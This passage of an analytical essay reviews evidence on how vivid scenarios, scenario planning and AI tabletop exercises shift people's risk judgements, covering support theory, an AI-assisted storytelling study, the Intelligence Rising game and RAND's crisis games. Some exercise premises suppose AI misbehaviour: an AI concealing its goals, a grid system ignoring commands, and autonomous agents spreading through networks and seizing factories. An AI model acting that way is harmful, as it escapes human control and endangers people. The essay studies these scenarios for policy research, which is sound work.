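Tversky and Koehler developed a general account of how descriptions affect probability judgements in *Support Theory* (1994). They argued that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves. For example, people give a higher probability to death from "heart disease, cancer or other natural causes" than to death from "natural causes", although the two mean the same. The judged probability of a hypothesis H against its alternative A is

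P(H, A) = s(H) / [s(H) + s(A)]

where s stands for support, meaning how strong the evidence for a description seems to the person judging it. Replacing a general description with a list of specific possibilities usually increases its support, because the list reminds people of possibilities they had overlooked or makes them seem more substantial.

If an official gives "an AI system causes a serious blackout" a support of 4 and "no such blackout" a support of 96, she judges the probability of a blackout to be 4%. If an exercise then takes her through five ways the blackout could happen, and each gains a support of 3, the total for the blackout becomes 15 and her estimate rises to 15/111, or about 14%. Listing ways the grid could stay on has the opposite effect. If that raises the support for "no such blackout" to 135, her estimate falls to 10%. Facilitators who spend three hours on how things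 go wrong and five minutes on how they might go right therefore cause part of the increase in perceived risk that they later measure.

A detailed list can raise people's estimates even when they have no reason to take it as a hint from the researcher. Tversky and Koehler asked people to estimate what percentage of couples have as many children as the last digit of the respondent's own telephone number. Respondents could not read a hint into that digit, yet the estimates for the different digits added up to more than 100%. In a real exercise, players often do have reason to think that the organisers consider the scenario likely, which raises their estimates further.

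The theory also implies that the judged probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 100%. But Idson, Krantz and colleagues found totals both above and below 100% in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*. An official who puts the chance of a blackout at 10% may therefore not put the chance of avoiding one at 90%, so organisers can ask for both estimates.

Spelling out routes to an outcome can also teach people about routes they hadn't considered, so a higher estimate is not necessarily inflated. For example, an official might put the chance of a blackout at 4% because she knows of two routes to one, each with a 2% chance. The exercise shows her three more, and she has good reason to give each a 1% chance. If all five routes are mutually exclusive, her estimate should rise to 7%. If it rises to 20% instead, 13 of the 16 percentage points she added are inflation.

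Even the move to 7% is justified only if her original estimate left out the new routes. If she had instead begun at 7%, with 2% for each route she knew and 3% for "something I haven't thought of", the exercise would have identified the routes behind that 3%, and her total should not change. Organisers can check what the original estimate covered by including a line for "any other cause" in the first survey. They also need specialists to estimate the chance of each route, because a participant who has just spent an hour on one route may overestimate its chance as well.

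### Risks that feel close

People can think a risk is quite likely and still feel that it has little to do with them. Psychologists call this psychological distance. An event feels remote when it is far away in time or space, affects other people, or seems unlikely. People tend to think about distant events in abstract terms and close ones in concrete terms. For example, "disruption to satellite services" sounds like someone else's problem, but being stuck at a petrol station because the card machine has stopped working doesn't.

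*The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI could reduce this distance. A participant first answers questions about her daily life. Language models then write the beginning of an event set in that life, predict how it would affect her, and combine the two into a plot. She continues the story for six or seven minutes. Whenever she pauses, the system suggests a few words, which she can accept or ignore.

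The researchers ran two randomised experiments with American adults selected to match the population by age, sex and political party. In the first, with 1,007 people, one group wrote about waiting 14 months to see a medical specialist after cuts to the science funding that trains specialists. In the second, with 894 people, the scenario was a cyberattack on satellites. Each experiment had two control groups. One read a story by experts on the same general topic, and the other used the system to write about something unrelated, either meeting a celebrity or hearing sounds turn into colours. The table gives the average effects in standard deviations.

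| Topic | Compared with | Effect on closeness | Effect on policy attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science funding | Expert story | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| Science funding | Unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.10 (not statistically significant) |
| Satellite security | Expert story | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| Satellite security | Unrelated writing | 0.90 | 0.67 |

The simulations made both risks feel closer by about the same amount, but had a large effect only on attitudes to satellite security. On a scale from 0 to 100, people who had written about the attack rated how important satellite security was to them personally at 83 on average, compared with 72 for those who read the expert story and 69 for those who wrote about something else.

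Ashkinaze and colleagues think the difference arose because people already had settled views on science funding. In the previous two years, American news outlets had published 493 stories mentioning science funding and 17 mentioning satellite or space cybersecurity. In the control groups, political ideology explained 3.9% of the variation in attitudes to science funding and 0.7% of the variation in attitudes to satellite security. Participants were also about twice as likely to mention an existing opinion when commenting on the science experiment as on the satellite one. Within the science experiment, attitudes changed among people who knew little about the topic but hardly at all among the rest.

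This is a reasonable explanation, but the researchers did not vary how settled people's views were, and the two experiments differed in other ways. The first measured attitudes with two questions and the second with seven. One expert story was about a girl cured of cancer by a new treatment, while the other described a day without satellites. If the explanation is right, an AI exercise should change officials' attitudes most on topics they have barely considered and least on those their parties already argue about.

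The participants answered immediately after writing, and nobody asked them how likely they thought a satellite attack was. Their higher support for spending on satellite security may therefore mean that they gave the issue more priority without thinking an attack any more likely. Ashkinaze and colleagues acknowledge that their system could make an invented risk feel just as close as a real one.

### Bias or overdue correction

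Vividness can lead people to misjudge how likely an event is. Carroll's election experiment supports this. Only one candidate could win, and chance decided which victory each student imagined, so the gap between the two groups could not have come from one group having better evidence. Tversky and Kahneman mention similar effects outside the laboratory. For example, accidents seem more likely for a while after a person sees an overturned car by the road.

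The best reply is that people neglect dangers they have never experienced, and a vivid scenario makes up for the missing experience. Tversky and Kahneman cite a 1962 study by Kates, which found that flood plain managers rarely worried about floods larger than those they had recently seen. In *Unrealistic Optimism About Susceptibility to Health Problems* (Weinstein, 1982), 100 students compared their own chances of suffering 45 health problems and other dangers with those of their peers. The students were too optimistic about themselves for 34 of the 45, and the bias tended to be larger for problems they had not experienced. Some participants in the satellite experiment also learned facts, including one who had not realised how many of the things they used on a night out depended on satellites.

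Neglect explains why some estimates start too low, but a vivid scenario may raise a low estimate too far, or raise one that was already too high. Weinstein's students misjudged themselves relative to their peers, but they may not have underestimated the dangers overall. The security officials from NATO and partner countries tended to believe too many false statements. A method that makes any described event more believable could make such officials less accurate.

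To find out which account is right, researchers would need to use hazards whose frequency is known, including some that people already think are more common than they are. The figures below are invented.

| | A hazard people underrate | A hazard people overrate |
|---|---|---|
| True chance | 10% | 2% |
| Average estimate before | 4% | 6% |
| Average estimate after, if vividness inflates | 9% | 11% |
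| Average estimate after, if vividness corrects neglect | About 10% | 6% or lower |

Both accounts predict higher estimates for the hazard that people underrate, but they differ on the hazard that people overrate, so an organiser who tests only neglected risks cannot tell them apart. Researchers should also give a randomly chosen group the same facts in a dry briefing. If vividness itself improves judgement, people in the vivid exercise should end up closer to the true figures than those who had the briefing. None of the imagination experiments above made this comparison.

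In a study of 303 people during the Covid-19 pandemic, Sinclair, Hakimi and colleagues found that people's perception of risk was probably inaccurate but still predicted whether they followed public health guidelines. A second study, with 735 people, combined an imagined Covid scenario with information intended to bring perceived risk into line with actual risk. They concluded that pairing facts with imagined consequences improved people's perception of risk (summarised in MCAB Lab's *Imagination exercise helps people get a grip on real pandemic risks*). This is evidence for the combination rather than for imagination alone.

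The organisers of the grid exercise could do something similar by following the blackout scene with figures on how often large grids fail and how quickly operators restore them. They would have no comparable figures for an AI system that conceals its goals, so a participant's estimate for that part of the scenario could rise a long way without any data that might correct it.

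## What experiments on scenario planning found

Picturing one outcome in detail tends to make it seem more likely. Scenario planners try to counter this by having people picture several outcomes, and a few experiments have tested whether that works. In *A Scientific Exploration of Scenario Planning, Thinking, and Cognitive Biases* (2021), Crawford searched for studies of how scenario planning affects people's thinking. Of the 3,758 documents she started with, 16 met her criteria. Most of the studies had no control group. Every publication reported some effect, so Crawford suspects that studies with null results are less likely to be published.

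She could not pool the results statistically in a meta-analysis because the methods had too little in common and some papers left out necessary data. Another review, *Scenario planning as organizational intervention*, also ruled out a meta-analysis because there are hardly any large studies. In *The value of experiments in futures and foresight science*, Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2023) mention three more controlled experiments of their own, with findings to follow in two further papers. Wu (2025), in *Leveraging Generative AI for Expanding Strategic Thinking*, compared a traditional scenario workshop with an AI-assisted one among 32 managers at three Taiwanese firms. That comparison helps show how to run a workshop, but it does not test whether workshops change minds.

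### Wider ranges and higher confidence

In *Multiple Scenario Development* (1993), Schoemaker had MBA students forecast figures they chose, such as a profit margin or market share, and give a range around each forecast. The students gave wider ranges after working with scenarios. Wider ranges are an improvement if people start out overconfident, as the NATO and partner officials did.

Kuhn and Sniezek (1996), in *Confidence and Uncertainty in Judgmental Forecasting*, seemed to find the opposite. They had 186 psychology undergraduates read one scenario, two scenarios or none, and then forecast quantities such as world population and Chicago's murder rate over the next fifty years. Reading any scenario made participants more confident in their forecasts. Those who read two conflicting scenarios were no less confident than those who read one.

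In *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (2014), Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues suggest two possible reasons why Kuhn and Sniezek's results conflict with Schoemaker's. Only Kuhn and Sniezek used a control group, and Schoemaker's students knew more about what they were forecasting than Kuhn and Sniezek's participants did.

The results also conflict less than they appear to, because a confidence rating and a range measure different things. Kuhn and Sniezek collected both. By Crawford's account, people who read a single scenario gave narrower ranges, while those who read a high one and a low one gave wider ranges, although their confidence ratings had gone up too. Joan Pritchard, the invented energy official, could easily widen her range and become more confident as well. Before an exercise she might put the chance of an AI-caused blackout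 at 5% to 15% and rate her confidence at 4 out of 9. Afterwards she might say 2% to 25% and rate it at 6, because she feels she has thought the matter through. An organiser would conclude that the exercise had made her more certain if he asked only for the rating, but less certain if he asked only for the range.

Schoemaker's students did not always widen their ranges. When he asked them to write one-page scripts leading to extremely high and extremely low outcomes, the ranges narrowed. According to Crawford, he thought this happened because the students did not find their own extreme stories credible. An AI exercise that contrasts utopia with extinction could have the same effect on officials who find both far-fetched.

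Schoemaker suggests that when scenarios did widen people's ranges, one bias, the conjunction fallacy, counteracted another, overconfidence. A detailed story about an outcome outside their range persuaded people to extend it. This can work well when the original range is too narrow, but when it is already wide enough, the scenario introduces the conjunction fallacy with no overconfidence to offset.

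Specialist knowledge may make this error worse. Crawford describes workshops in which the psychologist Philip Tetlock had professionals write scenarios about the future of a country. Afterwards, they gave higher probabilities to extreme outcomes, both good and bad. In another workshop, participants considered how past events could have turned out differently, and they judged the alternatives more probable when rating them one by one than when rating them as a set. The effects were consistently stronger among specialists in the subject than among other professionals.

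### Forecasts that the researchers could mark

In *When providing optimistic and pessimistic scenarios can be detrimental*, Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal (2019) tested whether scenarios improve accuracy, which the evidence above does not show. They invented twenty weeks of sales figures for each of six phones and tablets and asked 68 business students to forecast the following week's sales. Every series varied randomly around an average of 125 units, so the best possible forecast was always 125. They randomly assigned each student to receive the figures alone, with a mildly optimistic and a mildly pessimistic scenario, or with a strongly optimistic and a strongly pessimistic one.

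The students also estimated the chance that actual sales would fall within 5% of their forecast. The researchers used these answers to calculate how much variation each student expected, expressed as a standard deviation.

| Group | Average error of forecast (units) | Expected variation, calm series (true value 12.5) | Expected variation, erratic series (true value 25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No scenarios | 16.9 | 4.8 | 5.4 |
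| Mild pair | 24.3 | 5.5 | 6.3 |
| Strong pair | 23.4 | 5.4 | 5.3 |

The scenarios increased the average error by around 40%, which made the students' production decisions worse. Forecasting software had an average error of 10.7. All three groups were badly overconfident, expecting about the same variation in the erratic series as in the calm ones, and the scenarios made no significant difference to this. Goodwin and colleagues think the students paid attention to whichever scenario agreed with the latest sales figure and discounted the other. If sales had just risen, the optimistic scenario would have seemed to explain why, and the students would have mistaken a random rise for a trend.

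This was a hard test for scenarios because the sales figures came from a random process, so no story about them could be informative, whereas a good AI scenario can teach an official something true. Still, the experiment is evidence against the idea that showing people a good future and a bad one is enough to make them less sure of themselves. It also suggests that in AI exercises held soon after a widely reported AI failure, officials might accept the gloomy scenario and ignore the hopeful one, even if the organisers gave both equal time.

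Seeing an opposing scenario can also change how people judge the first one. *Contrast effects in judgmental forecasting* reports two experiments in which people forecast product demand or a stock market index, assuming a given scenario came true. Their forecasts depended on whether they had also seen a scenario describing the opposite future, which, as the paper points out, should not have mattered. Organisers who want to compare sessions therefore need to keep the whole set of scenarios the same, not just the one they are asking about.

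### Effects on choices

Scenarios look more useful in experiments where people choose a course of action rather than forecast a number. In *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning*, Meissner and Wulf (2013) studied framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when the same facts are worded differently. For example, officials might buy a safety system that "works in 90 of 100 attacks" but reject one that "fails in 10 of 100". Of the 252 graduate management students in the experiment, some completed a full scenario planning process in a one-day facilitated session, some completed part of it, some used traditional strategic planning tools, and some served as a control group.

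Scenario planning reduced the framing bias, but only when students completed the full process. Crawford thinks the partial version may have reduced the bias no more than having no planning exercise at all, so organisers who cut a day's programme to ninety minutes for busy ministers may lose this benefit. Students who used scenario planning also rated the quality of their decisions more highly than those who used the traditional tools. Such self-ratings are weak evidence, but the framing result does not rely on them.

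*Testing the Scenario Hypothesis* (2017) compared scenarios with forecasts. Participants recommended a strategy for managing a fishery with several objectives and a highly uncertain future. They all used a decision support tool, which presented the uncertainty either as scenarios or as a forecast. The two groups explored the options in similar ways, but people who saw scenarios were significantly more likely to choose a robust strategy, meaning one that performed well across the full range of uncertainty. A survey of perceived risk could miss this effect, because a person can choose a robust strategy without believing that any particular danger has become more likely.

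### Practitioners judging real investments

Phadnis and colleagues studied transport planners in one-day workshops at a US state transportation department, a port and a federal agency. Each organisation wanted advice on freight infrastructure for the next thirty years. The organisers chose participants for their knowledge of the region, typically owners of freight carriers, transport executives from large firms and managers from government planning agencies. The workshops had no control group because the agencies wanted to use everyone's advice.

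A few days before each of the first two workshops, experts said in an online survey whether the agency should make each of 15 or 16 investments, and how confident they were. The researchers then randomly assigned the experts to different scenarios, balancing the groups by type of employer, and sent each person a brochure about their scenario. On the morning of the workshop, each group watched a video about its scenario and discussed what the region would need if it came true. Each member then placed poker chips on a voting sheet to divide 100 points among the investments and veto up to three as wasteful. The experts then filled in the survey again. After lunch, they watched the videos for all the scenarios, heard the other groups' conclusions and looked for investments that would be useful in most futures and wasteful in none. They then filled in the survey a third time.

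By the end of the day, 55.1% of the judgements in Study I, at the state department, and 69.5% of those in Study II, at the port, had changed, but average confidence had not. In Study II, it was 0.811 before the workshop and 0.814 after it, on a scale where 1 means certain. Phadnis and colleagues conclude that using several scenarios does not change experts' overall confidence, which contradicts both earlier experiments.

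The share of changed judgements is weaker evidence of the workshops' effect than it seems. Any shift in recommendation or confidence counted as a change, even one from "very likely" to "likely". People who answer the same survey twice often choose a neighbouring answer for no particular reason, and nobody measured how often these experts would have done so without a workshop. Study II used seven levels of confidence and Study I only four, which may be one reason why Study II recorded more changes. Random changes would also leave the average unchanged.

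The direction of the changes is better evidence. After the morning session of Study II, the researchers looked at changed judgements about investments that an expert's own group had voted useful or wasteful in its scenario. Of 62 changed judgements about useful investments, 39 had become more favourable, and of 70 about wasteful ones, 48 had become less favourable. Altogether, 87 of the 132 judgements, or about two-thirds, moved in the direction that the scenario suggested, a pattern that careless ticking would not produce. Experts whose scenario had booming ports, for example, tended to become more favourable towards investing in ports, although nobody had given them evidence that this scenario was more likely than the others.

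Some of this movement may have come from colleagues rather than from the scenario. After a discussion, the experts themselves voted on which investments were useful, so one persuasive port director could have swayed both the vote and the survey answers. A tabletop exercise also combines a scenario with discussion, so the result is still relevant to one, but it doesn't show how the scenario would have affected someone reading it alone.

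### Whether certainty protects a judgement

Experts were about half as likely to change a judgement if they began with the highest level of confidence in it. In Study I, they changed 36.3% of these judgements after the morning session, compared with 72.6% of the rest. In Study II, the figures were 36.5% and 76.4%.

Phadnis and colleagues offer two explanations. People may discount a scenario that contradicts a firm belief, or the scale may have left them no room to register greater certainty. The second explanation could account for the whole difference. An expert who is already certain that the agency should build a rail line can only become less sure, while one who is fairly sure can move in either direction. If a workshop affected everyone equally and pushed people in each direction equally often, certain people would show half as many changes as the others. Half of 72.6% is 36.3%, the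 figure in Study I, and half of 76.4% is 38.2%, close to the figure in Study II.

We can't tell from these two studies whether certain people are as open to persuasion as anyone else.

### A shift towards flexible plans

Study III, at the federal agency, tested whether scenarios make experts prefer plans they can adjust later. Its 27 participants chose one of four investment strategies for each of 13 types of infrastructure, such as border crossings and ocean ports. The strategies ranged from building specific projects, the least flexible, to setting aside money for that type of infrastructure without yet saying how to spend it.

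| Strategy | Share of choices before | Share of choices after |
|---|---|---|
| Option 1 (least flexible) | 65.2% | 50.1% |
| Option 2 | 15.1% | 15.4% |
| Option 3 | 12.3% | 23.1% |
| Option 4 (most flexible) | 7.4% | 11.4% |

The experts moved towards flexibility, but half of their choices were still the least flexible option. Phadnis and colleagues suggest that the experts may have thought American infrastructure was in such poor condition that building could not wait. Alternatively, scenarios may have only limited power to make people keep their options open.

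The questionnaire described how the four strategies differed in flexibility, which may have hinted at the answer the organisers hoped for. The statistical tests also treated all 351 answers as independent, although each expert gave 13 of them. If each expert's answers had a correlation of 0.1 with one another, the design effect would be 1 + 12 × 0.1 = 2.2, and the 351 answers would carry about as much information as 160 independent ones. On a simple test that allows for this, the fall in support for Option 1 would still be statistically significant, but with a correlation of 0.3 it would be borderline.

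These three workshops are valuable because the participants were practitioners judging real proposals, and the agencies told them their advice would count. However, the participants were not accountable for the results, each took part only once, and nobody surveyed them again. Phadnis and colleagues list how long the effect lasts as a question for future research, and they think repeated use of scenarios, as at Shell, might affect executives differently.

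### Relying more on intuition

Bodin, Chermack and Coons (2016), in *The Effects of Scenario Planning on Participant Decision-Making Style*, asked whether scenario planning changes how people make decisions in general. The paper reports results for 170 people, from line workers to executives, at ten American organisations, although its subtitle refers to four companies. They typically attended two or three workshops, where they identified uncertainties, commented on four scenarios written by the researchers, and worked out the risk and return of their main decisions in each scenario. Before and after the workshops, they rated statements about themselves from 1 to 5. A comparison group of 44 people filled in the same survey but attended no workshops.

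| Decision style | Participants before | Participants after | Comparison group before | Comparison group after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 3.78 | 2.71 | 2.97 | 2.96 |
| Intuitive | 2.91 | 4.02 | 2.68 | 2.66 |
| Dependent on others' advice | 2.85 | 3.57 | 2.89 | 2.96 |
| Avoiding decisions | 2.36 | 1.67 | 2.31 | 2.77 |
| Spontaneous | 2.54 | 1.85 | 3.01 | 2.94 |

Participants came to see themselves as more intuitive, more willing to consult others and less likely to put off decisions. They also saw themselves as much less rational. Bodin and colleagues welcome this as a move away from linear assumptions towards more creative decisions. They compare working through scenarios to creating memories of the future, which participants can then draw on like experience.

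The survey items also support a less favorable reading. The rational style includes double-checking sources, and the intuitive style includes caring more about whether a decision feels right than whether there is a rational reason for it. If a health minister's answers shifted from the rational style toward the intuitive one after an AI exercise, her officials might reasonably worry. Intuition is most useful to people with long experience of similar situations, and nobody has that with highly capable AI. The change may also be a response shift, because people who have just tested their decisions against four futures may judge their usual methods more harshly.

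The comparison group does not resolve this. The researchers chose its members for their willingness to fill in two surveys, and their rational score was 0.81 points lower than the participants' at the outset. They also had no reason to think that anyone hoped their answers would change. The large shifts suggest that the workshops made an impression on people, but the study did not test whether anyone's decisions changed or improved.

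### Abandoning a strategy that used to work

Healey and Hodgkinson (2024), in *Overcoming strategic persistence*, observed decisions rather than asking about them. Participants played several rounds of a business simulation in which they had to change strategy to succeed. Some carried out a multiple scenario analysis, imagining different futures for their industry. These players were more likely to come to believe in a new strategy, and so to switch to the winning one. The analysis had less effect on players who had done very well with the old strategy.

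Of these experiments, this one comes closest to linking a change of mind with a change of action. Imagining other futures led players to switch strategies by making an alternative seem credible. An AI exercise might therefore change little if it alarms officials about their current policy without giving them another policy they believe in.

However, the game was designed to reward switching, so it can't show whether scenario analysis helps people recognise when a strategy has stopped working or simply makes them readier to drop whatever they are doing. A second version, in which the old strategy kept working, would distinguish the two. If players who imagined several futures abandoned that strategy as well, the method would be encouraging change rather than good judgement. A scenario exercise could then lead a ministry to drop a sound policy on AI in hospitals.

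### One scenario steers opinion towards itself

The port experts moved towards whatever suited the scenario they had worked through that morning. An AI exercise that puts every player through the same scenario is likely to move them all in the same direction, so the organisers partly choose what the players will recommend when they choose the scenario. If Pritchard and her colleagues spend three hours on a grid that ignores commands, manual backup controls will look like an obvious purchase. If they spend the time on a future in which AI keeps the grid stable and the ministry can't hire enough engineers to run it, they may prefer to spend the money on training.

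Using several scenarios helps only if people take more than one of them seriously. *How Scenario Planning Influences Strategic Decisions*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, describes how the delivery company UPS considered four scenarios before it bought the retail chain Mail Boxes Etc. in 2001. One of them, about a deregulated global market, convinced managers to invest in shops. The managers may well have been right, but by this account the other three scenarios had little influence on the purchase.

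Organisers of AI exercises could copy the freight workshops by randomly assigning each player to one of two or more scenarios in the morning, surveying them, then bringing everyone together in the afternoon and surveying them again. Suppose support for manual controls rises by 25 percentage points among officials who worked through the blackout and falls by 5 among those who worked through the engineer shortage. With enough people in each group, the organisers could attribute the 30-point gap to the choice of scenario. They could then measure how much the gap narrows after the groups hear from each other. If support rises in both groups, the case for the controls doesn't depend on which of the scenarios people worked through.

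This comparison is easier to arrange than one with a control group because everyone can take part. However, it can't detect effects that all the scenarios share, such as greater concern about AI after a day spent discussing it. Measuring those effects requires a comparison with people who did not attend.

### The most certain participants may move least

Organisers often most want to reach senior officials who are sure that AI poses no serious risk or that it will ruin everything. The freight workshops suggest that such people change their answers less, although the limits of the scale may explain that result. Healey and Hodgkinson's simulation suggests the same about people whose past success gives them reason to trust their current approach. A minister who has built a career on adopting new technology quickly is in a similar position.

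An average can hide the difference between certain and uncertain participants. If an exercise raises scores by 20 points in the undecided half of a group and doesn't change them in the certain half, the organisers will report an average rise of 10 points, which describes neither half. They should ask about confidence beforehand and report the results for the two groups separately. They also need questions that let every participant record a change. Asking for a probability helps, because an official who would tick "certain" on a short scale may mean 90%, 99% or 99.9%, and she can revise that figure up or down after the exercise.

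Phadnis and colleagues suggest that scenarios for senior executives may need to be very detailed, with strong arguments for why and how events would unfold, because people base their confidence on the amount and strength of the evidence they have. But added detail also makes a story seem more likely than it is. A longer scenario for a sceptical energy minister should therefore add evidence she can check, such as how many engineers still know how to run the grid by hand, rather than more plot.

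## What AI exercises do and what their records show

Most of the experiments on scenario planning used students, and the few with practitioners were about freight or ordinary business decisions. AI exercises have included former deputy secretaries, military officers and serving civil servants, but organisers have usually recorded what these players said during the game, not what they believed before and after it. The fullest records come from Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about the race to build powerful AI, and from the two-hour crisis meetings about AI that RAND stages.

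### A session of Intelligence Rising

The game began at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge. According to CSER's *Intelligence Rising*, Shahar Avin, a researcher there, thought of it after taking part in a three-person role-play about the future of AI that ended badly in 2017. A session has four to twelve players and lasts about four hours, or about three in an abridged version. But Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025) reported that Ross Gruetzemacher, one of the game's creators, said attempts to shorten it hadn't really worked. He also prefers to run it in person, because online players tend to lose interest or answer their email.

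The briefing slides, *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, divide the players into four teams: the United States, China, and the technology companies Alphabet and Tencent. Each team has AI researchers and scores for military power, soft power, cyber power and budget. The teams get ten minutes to settle into character and plan. In every round a team takes two actions, at least one of them in public, and assigns all its researchers to basic research or to new products and capabilities. Discoveries bring rewards, such as another researcher for a paper on a general language model or a point of soft power for automated propaganda.

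Suppose Joan Pritchard, the invented energy official, plays Alphabet. She publicly announces a safety institute with the American team and secretly tries to hack Tencent. The facilitator rolls several dice, and each five or six counts as a success. If one success is enough, three dice give her a 70% chance (1 − (2/3)³). The facilitator then tells everyone how the world has changed. Each round takes about half an hour and represents two years, so four to six rounds cover eight to twelve years. Players negotiate throughout. If they sign a treaty, the facilitator can ask each team in private whether it will comply or cheat.

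A team wins if one of its powers stays three points above the next highest for a full round. It can also win by safely developing a transformative technology such as artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches humans across most or all kinds of intellectual work. Everyone loses if global stability falls to zero or if anyone develops such a technology without enough safety measures. After the game, the facilitator sums up and the players discuss what happened.

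CSER says the game is meant to make radically transformative AI and its risks "feel more plausible" to policy teams and students, teach them lessons from AI governance research, and let researchers study how the players think. Raising awareness of catastrophic risk is therefore an explicit goal. But making a future feel more plausible doesn't make it more likely, so the game could achieve this goal and still leave players with worse estimates of how likely that future is.

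*Exploring AI Futures Through Role-Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020), an early account of the game, describes more than 30 events with 3 to 70 participants each. It calls role-play promising both for exploring AI futures and for training people to think about them.

### What three facilitators saw in 43 games

Three facilitators later pooled their observations from 43 games played between 2020 and 2024, but did not question the players. They found that technology firms generally ended up in a race, stressing safety to governments while often neglecting it themselves. Governments that fell behind sometimes attacked to stop the leader from deploying transformative AI. In the few games where teams agreed to slow down or to build the technology together, somebody usually cheated. Almost every game had at least one player who championed safety, but no team delayed deployment because of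 an immediate safety concern, although the facilitator spelled out that option in almost all the games.

The rules encourage some of this behaviour. A team that wants to be three points ahead of everyone else has to keep advancing, and teams are also briefed to put all their researchers to work in every round. A team that waits in the last round never gets to deploy anything, whereas a real company that spends another year on safety tests can still sell its product the year after. The players' refusal to delay is therefore weaker evidence about companies than it seems. The exceptions may be more informative, because the players went against the incentives. Some groups paused development before reaching AGI, or coordinated between the United States and China, and the facilitators report that their games often ended better.

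The facilitators report that running the games also changed their own views. They became significantly more concerned about an AI race, and especially about a war over AI. They also became more accepting of China finishing first, particularly under an agreement that protects the autonomy of Western states. The study describes no other change of view in any detail, and facilitators are unusual subjects because they watch dozens of games, while a player may see only one. They were also AI researchers in the years when ChatGPT appeared, and might well have grown more worried without running the games.

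The facilitators' view of China shows why a change in belief needs checking for accuracy. It rests partly on games in which the China team took safety seriously, but the players came mostly from the United States and Europe, and many were more comfortable playing Western roles than Chinese ones. The facilitators also found that a change from a Democratic to a Republican president usually disrupted cooperation on AI, but they noticed that American players struggled to switch from playing one party's president to playing the other's. In 2025 Gruetzemacher told Axios that real events were following the pattern of the games. The games can't establish whether he is right or whether Chinese officials are careful about AI safety, because the players' own assumptions determine how a Chinese minister or a Republican president behaves in them.

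The facilitators also believe that the game can change players' beliefs a great deal. They saw people become more willing to discuss transformative AI as a real possibility, and more aware of how other teams could thwart a good plan. Players' worries usually moved from privacy, disinformation and bias in the early rounds to catastrophe in the later ones. This shift is hard to interpret because the technology becomes more dangerous as the game goes on, so a player who talks about catastrophe in round five may simply be following the story. The facilitators present all this as impressions from conversations during and just after games.

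### The missing evaluation of players

Better evidence may exist but remain unpublished. CSER says that players fill in surveys before and after the game, and that papers drawing on these and other observations will appear "shortly". In 2024 the facilitators also mentioned a separate study, using surveys and interviews, of how the game influences players. Lara Mani, a CSER researcher, was to be its lead author. Her profile at Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy, *Lara Mani*, describes her use of role-playing games to increase awareness of AI safety and ethics. She is well placed to run this study because she had already studied whether video games help people learn about volcanic hazards. The study's results do not seem to have been published as of December 2026.

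The lack of published survey results is a significant gap. More than 250 people from governments, technology firms, think tanks and elsewhere have played the game, according to Brammer, Vora and colleagues in *Science 2030*. Even without a control group, surveys from before the game would show what players believed when they arrived, which the facilitators could only guess. Nothing indicates that a null result explains the delay, and academic papers are often late for ordinary reasons. But until the results appear, the case that Intelligence Rising changes players' minds depends on the judgement of people who designed and ran it.

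### RAND's two-hour crisis meetings

RAND's "Day After AGI" games, which it runs through a programme named Infinite Potential, take half as long and require no preparation. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the format and reports on four games that used the same scenario. Ten to sixteen players usually play the Principals Committee, the group of senior American officials who advise the president on national security. The facilitator plays the National Security Advisor.

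In the first turn, a cyberattack has taken over vehicles, drones, robots and parts of the water and power systems. It has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, similar attacks are under way around the world, and nobody knows who is responsible. An expert briefs the players, who ask questions and discuss what to tell the president. The second turn is set a week later. The players learn that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack, are spreading through the world's digital systems and have begun to seize factories. The agents don't communicate, and nobody knows their goals. After the players debate what to do, the facilitator asks them to look back on their first response. Some groups also consider what could have prevented the crisis.

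The players disagreed about how to respond because they disagreed about who was behind the attack. They thought an attack by China would be an act of war and call for moves to pre-empt Chinese action around Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China, and if it was a rogue AI, they wanted rapid cooperation with China to lock down networks. Because a government can hardly mobilise against China while cooperating closely with it, the players asked for a faster way to identify an attacker. They also looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as hardening critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised.

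Current or former officials filled 17 of the 50 places across the four games, and analysts from RAND and elsewhere filled the other 33. All eleven players in the fourth game were officials, while the third had one official and eleven analysts, nine of them junior. A finding that Smith and colleagues attribute to all four games therefore comes partly from a game with hardly any decision-makers.

During each game, a notetaker records the issues players argue about, the capabilities they wish they had and the plans they wish had been prepared in advance, along with needs that the discussion only implies. RAND analysts who watched the games then compare the notes and identify common themes. The after-action report, meaning the organisers' written account of what players said and what follows from it, lists these themes as issues, capabilities and "playbooks". It reports that "many" participants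 held a view, or that a topic came up in two games, but it doesn't give the number of players who supported each point, even for points raised in all four games.

The number of games behind each publication also varies. RAND's first report, on the Two Moonshots scenario, drew on six games, according to Rich Girven, who works on the programme. A later RAND synthesis covers 26 games played from June 2025 to February 2026 across five other scenarios, including one on an energy crisis in Europe and one on the Korean peninsula. Together with the Robot Insurgency report, that makes 36 games. RAND has run many more than that. Girven counts 52 games and 1,400 player hours in about a year, which works out at 13 or 14 players per game, and RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* puts the total in the hundreds.

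### Crisis exercises in three European governments

RAND's European branch ran exercises in the same format in Germany, the Netherlands and France, with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian research institute. The players were all senior officials, fifteen to twenty in each country, so these exercises are more relevant to decision-makers than the Robot Insurgency games. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes what happened.

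The officials played the cabinet of a government that had publicly backed and funded FlowGPT, a fictional AI model that criminals were now using for large-scale cyberattacks. To act against its developer, which they had promoted as a national asset, they had to admit a failure. In the second turn, a competing model appeared with the same abilities, few safeguards and open weights. Anyone could download and run it, so any influence the government had over FlowGPT's developer was now of little use.

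The officials had no agreed thresholds for when an AI incident becomes a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it. This is one of the more convincing findings in these records because it describes what the players did, rather than what they said when asked whether thresholds would be useful. The officials also lacked a baseline assessment of how exposed their infrastructure was, so they couldn't decide what to protect first.

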